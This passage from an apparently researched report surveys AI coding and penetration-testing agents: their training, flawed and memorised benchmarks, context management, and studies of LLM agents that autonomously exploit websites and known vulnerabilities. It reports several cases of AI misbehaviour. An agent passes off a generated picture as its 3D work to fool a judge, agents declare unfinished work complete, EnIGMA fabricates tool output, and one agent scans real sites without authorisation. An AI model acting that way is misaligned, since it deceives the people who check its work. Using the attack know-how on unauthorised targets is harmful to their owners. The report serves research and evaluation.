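The general method is public, but most of the details of commercial training are not. In January 2025, DeepSeek described training its R1 model with rewards for correct mathematical answers and for code that passed tests, though R1 mostly produced long single replies rather than acting through tools. When OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex, it said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, and that the model could run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the full set of training tasks, the exact mix of rewards or the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning,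 so outsiders can't calculate how much of a new model's improvement comes from it.

### Better models, training and harnesses

Open projects give a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning improves a coding agent. In July 2025, the research group Agentica and the company Together AI released DeepSWE-Preview with its training data and code. They started with Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model, and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks, using tests as the reward. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, rose from 23 to 42 percent. The underlying model and the harness stayed the same, so the training accounts for the difference. Qwen's original training data may have included some of the benchmark's solutions, but that would have raised both scores.

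Other comparisons hold the harness fixed and change the model. With the shell-only mini-swe-agent, GPT-4o from 2024 solved about 22 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and the best models a year later solved over 74 percent. As Willison points out, the benchmark's maintainers run these tests, so the results don't depend on each company's choice of harness. The newer models had both more general ability and more training for tool use, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to this large improvement.

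The SWE-agent ablation is the cleanest comparison of harnesses, with the same model's score rising from 11 to 18 percent. Bechard and colleagues found an even larger effect on office tasks when they replaced narrow tools with a shell. But a harness's value depends on the model, so progress can't be divided into fixed shares between the two. A company can also train a model on the tools its product provides, in which case the model and the harness no longer improve independently.

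Published scores often combine the effects of the model and its harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A higher score after that date may therefore reflect the new harness as well as a new model.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because many of the problems in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to have one right answer. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500. AI companies then reported their scores on the new benchmark with almost every new model.

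In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the coding ability of frontier models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that did not appear in the issue. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description.

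The sample consisted of problems that were difficult for a model, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Even so, the 82 flawed problems (59.4 percent of the 138 sampled) make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, barely above the best score at the time.

Some models did solve problems of this kind, apparently because they had seen relevant material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later release of Django had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.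 Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its identification number alone, including the line numbers of the change.

A rising score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers. OpenAI competes with the companies it was comparing, but Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same kind of questioning turned up fewer and milder cases. The early scores remain useful as history, because 1.96 percent is a low score even if memorisation raised it.

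### FrontierCode 2.0

Passing tests is also a low standard for code that other people will have to maintain. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, measures whether maintainers would merge a change into their project. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. In the previous version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent receives a repository and one issue, and works alone in an isolated environment. Hidden tests and a list of criteria from the maintainers then determine the grade. The criteria cover style and the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour.

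Some criteria are blocking, and a change that fails one scores zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted total of the criteria met, so 45 percent does not mean maintainers would accept 45 percent of the changes. The instructions are deliberately incomplete. For example, if an issue describes a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, a thorough agent should fix both. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67 percent more files than those in version 1.1, and the tasks now include security patches. One of the agents Cognition used to audit the tasks found a vulnerability in a project's published code, and the company reported the vulnerability to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

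Version 2.0 separates models that had scored similarly on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6 to 45.5 percent, while Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5 to 26.3 percent. Franzen reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent in November, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1. Fable and Carbon ran at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts, so the gap between their scores is not purely a difference between the models.

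The effort setting greatly affects cost. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at its maximum setting for nearly the same score, even though its tokens are half the price. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting just below. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in a benchmark on which such agents still have room to improve, but the maintainers' criteria are closer to real acceptance than hidden tests alone.

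### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do jobs that are mostly not programming. According to Epoch AI, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

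When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1 percent and dates the rise to July 2026.

Part of this rise came from changes to the harness. The testers ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, and added a tool that takes screenshots, clicks and types, so the agents could operate graphical programs. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the critic had no more objections or the budget ran out. The testers found that this improved the results, because the working agents tended to overrate their own work. Fable 5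 had a budget of $150 per project, instead of the usual $50, because its tokens cost more.

Having people judge the finished projects is slow and expensive compared with running a software test, so the testers tried to automate it. They adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with people about older models, then applied it to two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect it to notice this, which takes the same skills that the agent lacked. This makes reinforcement learning harder to apply to such work, because a model trained against this judge would be rewarded for pictures like that one.

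The agents' success rate was also no lower on projects that took the professional longer, so time horizons, which summarise ability by the length of task an agent can complete, are a poor measure of their ability at this work. When the testers published the July results, agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

Even a high automation rate would leave much of a job undone. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. Epoch AI tried current models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against Epoch's criteria. Hong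 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covers a later round with six models and reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

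## How an agent keeps track of a long task

An agent that works overnight may make hundreds or thousands of tool calls, so its history outgrows the context window. At 1,000 tokens per cycle, a 200,000-token window is full after 200 cycles, and the harness then has to leave something out. The simplest method is a sliding window, which drops the oldest text first, so a password the agent found in the first hour disappears even if the agent needs it in the fifth.

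A model becomes less reliable before its context window is full, so a larger window delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less reliably as the context grows. The model relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, and most of its training texts are short. In a test by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94 percent with the window up to 40 percent full to 78 percent at 60 percent full and 61 percent at 80 percent full.

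### Clearing and summarising old history

The mildest remedy is to delete old tool results and keep the rest of the history. A coding agent can always read a file again, but a security tester's agent may be unable to get a result again if the target has since changed or locked the account. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old results improved performance on a set of search tasks by 29 percent, or by 39 percent when combined with a tool for saving notes. In a separate test of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84 percent. Anthropic was launching both features and ran the search evaluation internally, so outsiders can't check the figures.

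Compaction goes further and replaces the whole history with a summary, which the model writes when the history approaches the limit. In Claude Code, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out redundant messages and tool output. The harness also adds back the five most recently used files. The summary may omit a detail that seems unimportant at the time but matters later, such as an odd reply from a server.

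Repeated summaries make this worse. If each summary preserves a particular detail with probability 0.9, the chance that the detail survives five summaries is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial solution, in which the harness also writes every event to a permanent log outside the context window. The agent can retrieve any part of the log, but it first has to notice that it is missing something.

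### Notes and fresh starts

An agent can also write notes to a file and read them later. These notes survive any number of compactions. When Claude played a Pokémon video game, it kept maps, strategies and running counts over thousands of steps, and reread them whenever its context was cleared. But the agent loses whatever it did not write down, and a wrong note can mislead it each time it reads the file.

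If the agent keeps good notes, the harness can discard the history altogether. In a context reset, it starts a new agent with an empty context window and a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps. VentureBeat reports that two failures led Anthropic to design such handoffs for coding projects. Some agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through, so the next agent had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent would see that much of the work was done and declare all of it finished.

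In Anthropic's solution, the first agent turns the user's request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. AI Engineer, in its account of a 2026 talk by Anthropic staff, also mentions a progress file and the project's version history. Each new agent reads these files, works on one feature and leaves the project tidy for the next agent. Because unfinished features stay marked as unfinished, an agent is less likely to stop too soon.

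### Task lists and trees

A list works well when the tasks are known in advance, but in a penetration test each discovery opens new possibilities, so several systems use a tree whose branches are possible lines of attack. PentestGPT, an early assistant for testers, kept its tree as text that the model rewrote. Its successor, PentestGPT v2, by Deng and colleagues, keeps the tree in ordinary software, where the model can't garble it. When the agent works on one branch, the harness supplies the steps that led there, the known facts about that target and short summaries of the neighbouring branches. The agent doesn't see the other branches in detail, and the software may close a branch that would have succeeded.

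In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) moved most of the planning out of the model. Their system, CheckMate, stores known facts as formal statements. For each possible action, it also stores the facts the action requires and the kind of facts it may produce. The software works out which actions are currently possible, and the model picks one and carries it out. Either the software or a model then translates the output into new facts. This record prevents the agent from repeating finished work, but an observation that does not fit the system's vocabulary of facts does not affect the plan.

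Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications. It gained an interactive session on the target in 88 percent of attempts. Its success rate was over 20 percent higher than that of Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 20 tasks where the two were compared, it took less than half the time and money.

### Sub-agents and teams

A sub-agent is a separate run of a model that the main agent starts for one job. Its context initially contains only a description of that job. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens in its search but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the main agent's history short, but the main agent never receives the evidence that the summary omits, and the sub-agent may lack a fact from the main history that would have changed its search.

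Sub-agents can also work in parallel. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a Claude Code feature in which a lead agent divides a project among teammates that research, debug and build. Each teammate keeps its own detailed history and reports to the lead agent. Two teammates may duplicate each other's work, or make changes that conflict without either report mentioning the conflict.

### Five functions added to three agents

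*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave et al., 2025) measured several of these remedies in penetration testing, using 14 practice systems, each divided into 8 to 22 subtasks. Three of the six testing systems were standalone chat models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, were modular, with GPT-4 playing several roles such as planner and summariser.

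The researchers then added five functions to the modular systems, one at a time. Shared memory kept earlier results available throughout the test. Messaging passed one component's output to the next in a structured form. Context-conditioned tool use blocked unnecessary calls, such as those that repeated a completed subtask. Adaptive planning reordered the goals after a failure, and monitoring checked for changes in the network while the agent worked. The table shows the share of subtasks each system originally completed and the percentage-point gain from each function.

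| System | Original | Shared memory | Messaging | Conditioned tool use | Adaptive planning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +27.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +11.0 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

Adaptive planning helped most in two of the three systems. Shared memory did little for PenHeal, which already kept a persistent plan. Monitoring helped with intercepting network traffic, which all six original systems had completely failed to do.

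GPT-4 on its own scored 72.7 percent and Claude 64.6 percent, well above the original modular systems. But the paper's results for each type of task don't support the conclusion that dividing GPT-4 into components made it worse. Averaged over the seven types, they give PenHeal 73 percent and PentestGPT 69 percent, far above the starting figures in the table. The same calculation reproduces the published scores for GPT-4 and Claude exactly. People also intervened during the runs and may have supplied some of the memory that the chat models lacked. The study is reasonable evidence that planning and communication between components matter, but I would not rely on the size of any one gain.

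### Why penetration-testing agents fail

Deng and colleagues reviewed 28 systems and tested five of them with four models on 104 web exercises, 13 practice machines and a network of five computers. Two researchers classified the 200 failed runs and attributed 42 percent to missing tools, incorrect commands and similar gaps. In the other 58 percent, the agent had adequate tools and knowledge but managed the task badly. Forgetting earlier findings accounted for 18 percent of all failures, committing too early to one line of attack for 16 percent, poorly balancing information gathering with action for 12 percent, and failing to connect successful steps for another 12 percent.

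The researchers argue that these management failures share a cause, which is that agents can't tell how difficult a line of attack will be. A human tester who has failed five times usually tries something else. PentestGPT v2 imitates this judgement with a difficulty score for each branch of its tree:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the model's estimate of the remaining steps relative to other branches, E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate on the branch so far. H is relative because the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by about four on average but ranked the branches fairly well.

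The agent gathers more information when the score is above 0.6 and attempts the attack when it is below 0.3. Between those values, the model decides which to do. With H = 0.8, E = 0.4, C = 0.5 and S = 0.2, the score is 0.68, so the agent keeps investigating. If new evidence raises E to 0.9, the score falls to 0.53 and the model may choose to attack. The software closes a branch whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

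To see which parts of the system helped, the researchers started with GPT-5.2 and a plain shell and added one part at a time.

| Configuration | Web exercises solved | Practice machines fully compromised (of 13) | Network computers compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and sliding window | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With specialised tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tree and difficulty score added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
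| With external memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools made no difference on the network, where the agent had to connect findings from several computers. The external memory stores facts such as login details outside the conversation, and the researchers credit it for the agent's success on the fourth computer. One computer is weak evidence, and because they added the memory last, the experiment didn't test how much it would help without the tree.

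### Four recurring failures

Repeating an action is the most visible failure. Huang and colleagues attributed 68 percent of looping to prompts without a clear stopping condition and 22 percent to components that did not share information. METR found that newer models loop less, and Wang and colleagues saw Claude Code end stalled commands and try something else, but it still repeated work because it had no consistent plan.

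Agents now forget findings less often because more of the history fits in the context window. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at retrieving information from long contexts. But Deng and colleagues still got better results when they gave GPT-5.2 an external memory, so larger windows had not solved the problem by then.

There is less evidence that agents have become better at abandoning dead ends. On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT obtained scrambled passwords and made 47 failed attempts to recover the originals, even though a flaw in the login check made recovering them unnecessary. PentestGPT v2 found the flaw after it gave up on the passwords. On average, v2 followed a path for 5.1 steps before switching, compared with 12.4 for the original. Giving up sooner can also be a mistake. On another machine, v2 abandoned the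 correct approach after three attempts, because its difficulty score was as high for an undocumented system that requires invention as for a hopeless one. Extended reasoning raised web scores by 6 to 10 points for every system tested, but the gap between the designs remained.

Of the failures on long tasks, newer models have most clearly reduced stopping early, at least in one form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, so Anthropic's harness used context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way, and Anthropic removed the resets. An agent can still stop early because it wrongly concludes the job is done, which is a problem of checking rather than memory.

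### One agent or many

Many early designs divided a test among specialised agents, such as one to gather information and another to attack. Deng and colleagues regard this largely as a workaround for models that could not follow long instructions. The five systems they tested solved 27 to 39 percent of the web exercises with GPT-4o and 40 to 49 percent with GPT-5, so the choice of design mattered less with the better model. PentestGPT v2 itself is a single agent.

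Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a capable model in a general-purpose loop can be enough, but that the loop has to suit the model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 beat every specialised system they tested before they built CheckMate, although three of those systems ran on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. When Claude Code also ran on o4-mini, it never confirmed a vulnerability, whereas PentestAgent, a specialised system, did so on some targets with the same model. Sonnet 4.5 also did badly in a different general-purpose harness.

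Extra agents can also stop being worth their cost as models improve. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. A single agent built a program whose games did not respond to the controls. A team of three agents that planned, built and tested the program produced a playable game, but at more than 20 times the cost. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic no longer had to divide the building work into short stages, and the testing agent helped only with work near the limit of what the model could do alone.

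The strongest evidence for large teams comes from work that divides into independent pieces. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an 11-day run that proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the final result. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents did that work, and that 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database later reproduced a formal proof. A computer checks each theorem, so one agent can use another's result without rereading the proof. The later team also had a newer model, so its success does not show how much the additional agents contributed.

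Agents can divide up a search for software vulnerabilities in a similar way. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects and could review one another's findings on a shared forum. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the research, that coordinated Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 vulnerabilities using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. That is roughly 100,000 tokens per finding against 310,000, but about half of the group's findings were outside the folders that the independent agents had to search. Within the same folders, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per finding. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so coordination mainly changed where the agents looked.

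Teams did worse when the pieces depended on one another. On shared programming work, adding agents did not necessarily speed up progress, and some groups avoided conflicts by working in complete isolation. In another experiment, each agent held only part of the information needed for a decision. Even the best groups chose correctly only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information. An attack through a company network is closer to this kind of interdependent work, because a password from one computer may be needed to get into the next.

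## From advising a security tester to running the test

Security researchers had language models attacking practice machines within a year of ChatGPT's release. In August 2023, one group published an assistant that told a person which commands to type, and another published a short program that ran the model's commands automatically. Most of the systems below followed the second design. They also used newer models and more elaborate harnesses, so it takes some care to tell which of the two made them better.

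### PentestGPT and the person at the keyboard

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first measured how well ordinary chat models could guide a test. They took 13 practice machines from two training platforms, HackTheBox and VulnHub, and divided the known solutions into 182 steps so that a model got credit for partial progress. A certified tester typed in each command as the model gave it, even if it was clearly wrong, then pasted back the output and described anything graphical in words.

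GPT-4 completed 95 of the steps and broke into five machines, while GPT-3.5 completed 42 and broke into one. The models handled single steps well, such as running a scanner and reading its output, but they failed to keep track of the test as a whole. Forgetting earlier results was the most common cause of failure, in 74 of 195 trials. The models also tended to pursue whatever had come up last, and they suggested guessing passwords far more often than was useful.

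PentestGPT splits the job among three conversations with the model. One maintains the task tree and picks the next task, another turns that task into commands, and a third condenses the output. With GPT-4, it completed 58.6 percent more steps than GPT-4 alone. It solved eight of the eleven easy and medium machines, compared with five for GPT-4 alone, but made little progress on the two hard ones. Without the conversation that maintains the tree, the system completed only about half as many steps as the full version and fewer than GPT-4 alone, so dividing the work helped only when one part kept a record of the whole test.

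The team also tried ten recent HackTheBox machines, with five attempts at each, and 17 of the 50 attempts succeeded. The paper gives the number of machines solved as four, five and six in different places, and the individual results add up to five. The testers' skill may have helped a little in the original experiments, because they corrected commands the model had written for a different version of a tool.

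### A loop on a practice machine

In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) used a script instead of a person to run the commands GPT-3.5 proposed. The script told the model that it was an ordinary user of a Linux machine and wanted to become root, the account with full control. Testers call this privilege escalation, and it usually comes after a first break-in. The script ran each command on a deliberately vulnerable practice machine, put the output into the next prompt and repeated. The model routinely gained root access.

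Individual runs varied a good deal because the model would focus too narrowly on one aspect of the machine, though the results converged over tens of runs. The model sometimes asked for a list that could have revealed another weakness and then didn't use it, which the researchers interpreted as poor multi-step planning. It also occasionally tried to run a script that did not exist, probably because published accounts of attacks mention one by that name. The results are good evidence that the loop could work with a 2023 model, but the paper gives no success rate, and the only machine tested had several flaws.

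Happe and Cito tested planning separately. With a company's permission, they had Auto-GPT plan a security test of the company's systems. The plan was realistic, and Auto-GPT collected staff email addresses as possible phishing targets, but it declined to scan the network or send anything. This planner was not connected to the script that ran commands.

### Websites and known vulnerabilities

The agents that drew the most attention came from the University of Illinois in 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up 15 sandboxed websites, each with a different vulnerability, and told an agent to hack them without telling it what the vulnerabilities were. The harness, about 85 lines of code, gave the agent a browser, a shell, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web attacks. The researchers encouraged it to try different approaches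 and follow up promising ones.

With GPT-4, the agent succeeded in 42.7 percent of its attempts, and on 11 of the 15 sites (73.3 percent) it succeeded at least once in five attempts. That is below the roughly 94 percent of sites expected if every attempt had the same chance of success, because GPT-4 succeeded every time on two vulnerabilities and never on four others. The researchers suspect that the two easy ones appeared many times in GPT-4's training data because they are common teaching examples.

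GPT-3.5 solved one site in the same experiment, and eight openly available models solved none. Most of the open models could not use the tools properly. One of them, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time, but it did not adapt the attack to the site's responses.

The researchers also ran the agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected, and it found a vulnerability in one. They could not find contact details for that site's creator, which suggests that the test was unauthorised and therefore not a penetration test by the usual definition.

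Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, moved on to flaws in real software. They reproduced 15 published vulnerabilities in sandboxes, mostly in open-source web applications, and gave an agent each one's description from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) at least once in five attempts, and succeeded in 40 percent of individual attempts. With each of nine other models, it exploited none. Two widely used open-source scanners also failed on all 15, although several of the flaws were of a kind the scanners could not examine.

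Without the description, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities, or 7 percent. The researchers conclude that their agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them. But GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of those, so the description must also have helped with the attack itself. The agent typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. It took an average of 21 actions without the description, almost as many as the 24 it took with it.

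Each attempt cost $3.52, nearly all of it for the text the agent read. On average, it read 347,000 tokens of web pages and program output and wrote 1,700. At a 40 percent success rate, each working exploit cost $8.80. The researchers estimated that a human expert would cost $25, but they assumed the work would take half an hour at $50 an hour.

### What critics could not check

The 87 percent figure comes from 15 cases. They were not a random sample, because the researchers had to leave out closed-source products and anything they could not reproduce. Even with a random sample of that size, the success rate on similar vulnerabilities could plausibly be from about 60 to 98 percent.

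In a later version of *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) object that Fang's group published neither its code nor its prompts and withheld other details, such as which documents the website agent had read. Happe and colleagues conclude that this prevents comparison with earlier work and reduces the studies' impact. OpenAI had asked Fang's group not to release the one-day prompts, which the group offered on request. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack agent, but outsiders could not reproduce the headline number.

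The two groups describe the main experiment differently. Fang and colleagues write that the agent received the CVE description, and that many such descriptions contain no step-by-step instructions. Happe and colleagues write that the information included exploit code. Eleven of the 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely for those, but the agent could search the web and might have found a published exploit. Turning a short description into an attack is a much greater achievement than adapting an existing exploit, and Fang and colleagues' paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which the agent did.

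Happe and colleagues also dispute the remark that earlier work used only "toy problems". They argue that most professional testers spend their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure settings, much like those in practice exercises.

### EnIGMA's interactive tools

EnIGMA, a 2024 agent built on SWE-agent for capture-the-flag tasks, let a model use interactive tools such as debuggers. A simple harness starts a command, waits for it to end and returns the output. That does not work well with a debugger, which runs another program a little at a time and waits for an instruction after each stop. EnIGMA kept such sessions open, so the model could give an instruction, read the response and decide on the next one. It also summarised long outputs before adding them to the model's context.

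*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) reports that EnIGMA solved 13.5 percent of a benchmark of 200 competition tasks, more than three times the previous best. When its developers removed parts of the system to measure their effect, they found that the interactive tools, the more novel idea, accounted for a gain of 2.1 percent, while including worked solutions to similar problems in the prompt accounted for 6.2 percent.

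EnIGMA also describes a failure called soliloquizing, in which the model makes up a tool's output and continues as if it had run the tool. A benchmark that records only whether the agent found the flag cannot detect this.

### Four phases, and where they blur

The July 2026 survey covers 81 papers and arranges their designs in four phases. Each phase is supposed to solve the main problem of the one before.

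| Phase | Years | Design | Problem left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reasoning | 2023 | The model advises and a person runs the commands | A person must carry out every step |
| Single agent with tools | 2023–2024 | The model runs the tools itself | Long histories degrade its reasoning |
| Several agents | 2024–2025 | Specialised agents divide the test | Agents learn only techniques that people have recorded |
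| Reinforcement learning | 2025–2026 | The model trains on results a program can check, such as a captured flag | Successful attempts are rare, so training is slow |

This is a reasonable guide to what researchers were working on, but several systems do not fit. The survey uses PentestGPT as its example of text-only reasoning, but lists it in a table of papers as an agent with tools. PentestAgent, the example of a single agent, is a pipeline of four agents. Happe and Cito automated command execution in 2023, when PentestGPT appeared. PentestGPT's tree was already an attempt to handle long histories, which the survey treats as the problem left unsolved by the next phase.

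The first three phases describe how a harness divides up the work, while the last, reinforcement learning, is a way to train the model. A model trained this way can work alone or in a team. Pentest-R1, for example, was trained first on 500 expert walkthroughs and then by attempting capture-the-flag tasks.

The scores don't show steady progress from phase to phase either, because most systems report results on their own tests. PentestAgent completed 74.2 percent of its developers' 67 targets but 21 percent of AutoPenBench, a shared benchmark of 33 tasks. Pentest-R1 reached 24.2 percent there, about one task more. A model trained only on 1,000 worked examples, without reinforcement learning, reached 72.7 percent. He and colleagues caution against reading such results as steady progress, though they credit the field's advances to specific improvements in architecture rather than to larger models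 alone. Supporting that claim would require experiments that vary architecture and model size separately.

### A second look at 30 web tasks

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 web tasks covering 14 types of vulnerability. They chose the tasks from a benchmark whose makers had released no solutions, to limit the risk that models had memorised the answers. The researchers first solved all 30 by hand, which later let them see where each agent had gone wrong.

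The researchers built three harnesses. In the simplest, a single agent called the executor did everything through a shell and Python. The second added an evaluator, which judged each proposed action and could send it back for improvement. The third also added a planner, which used the results of some initial exploration to write a plan for the other two agents. The researchers ran each harness three times per task, with up to 50 steps per run. For comparison, they ran Claude Code once per task.

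| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Solved in all three runs | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 of 30 | not reported | 37 | $1.43 |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 12 | 32 | $0.90 |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 14 | 29 | $0.64 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 16 | 24 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | one run only | 46 | $1.26 |

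The paper's first finding is that Claude Code, with no special preparation for security work, matched the purpose-built designs. The comparison understates Claude Code's performance, because a GPT-5 design got credit for a task if any of its three runs succeeded, while Claude Code had only one run. The best GPT-5 design averaged between 17 and 18 of the 30 tasks per run, so Claude Code did slightly better on a single run, at about twice the cost.

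All the agents failed on much the same kinds of task. They missed flaws in a site's business logic, where every page works as programmed but the rules allow something they shouldn't. They also lost track during attacks that extract data piece by piece from indirect clues, and failed at attacks that depend on sending requests at almost the same moment.

The third finding is that the extra roles made success more consistent and cut the average cost by a third, although they did not increase the number of tasks that an agent could solve at least once. The single agent tended to wander. In one failed run, it had found a workable approach by step 31 but then spent most of its remaining steps searching the site's images for the flag. An agent with a plan gave up sooner when the plan was not working. However, the extra roles increased the average run time from under six minutes to about 15.

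The researchers attribute the shared limit of 19 solved tasks to fundamental weaknesses in how language models reason about security, not to faults in the harnesses. Their failure analysis only partly supports this, because at least part of the limit was in the harness. The planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 tasks, but the agents failed to exploit four of them. Three of those four involved cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and the agents had no browser to test it in. With a browser, they might have solved up to 22 tasks. AWE, a web-testing system described by He and colleagues, checks its attacks in a live browser. On the full benchmark, it solved 87 percent of the cross-site scripting tasks and two thirds of those that required extracting data from a database through indirect clues.

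The agents in this study fell well short of the near-human results that some companies had reported, and Bouchari and colleagues note that those companies had not published enough for anyone to verify the results. Teams of agents were more consistent and cost less than single agents, as earlier work had claimed, but they did not solve a wider range of tasks. Seven of the best design's eleven failures came from not recognising the flaw, which supports the earlier finding by Fang's group that recognising a vulnerability was a major obstacle. All the models in the study date from 2025, so the limit of 19 may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

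### How much came from the harness

Letting the model run its own commands seems to have added little to its success rate. Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, compared an automatic harness with a person using the ChatGPT website, both with GPT-4o, on three HackTheBox machines. Each approach completed between 15 and 25 percent of the steps, with the harness slightly ahead. The harness cost $96.20 across all the experiments, compared with $20 for a month of ChatGPT, but it did not need a person to copy and paste. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the loop mainly replaced the person's labour, which still matters a great deal because it lets one tester run many attempts at once.

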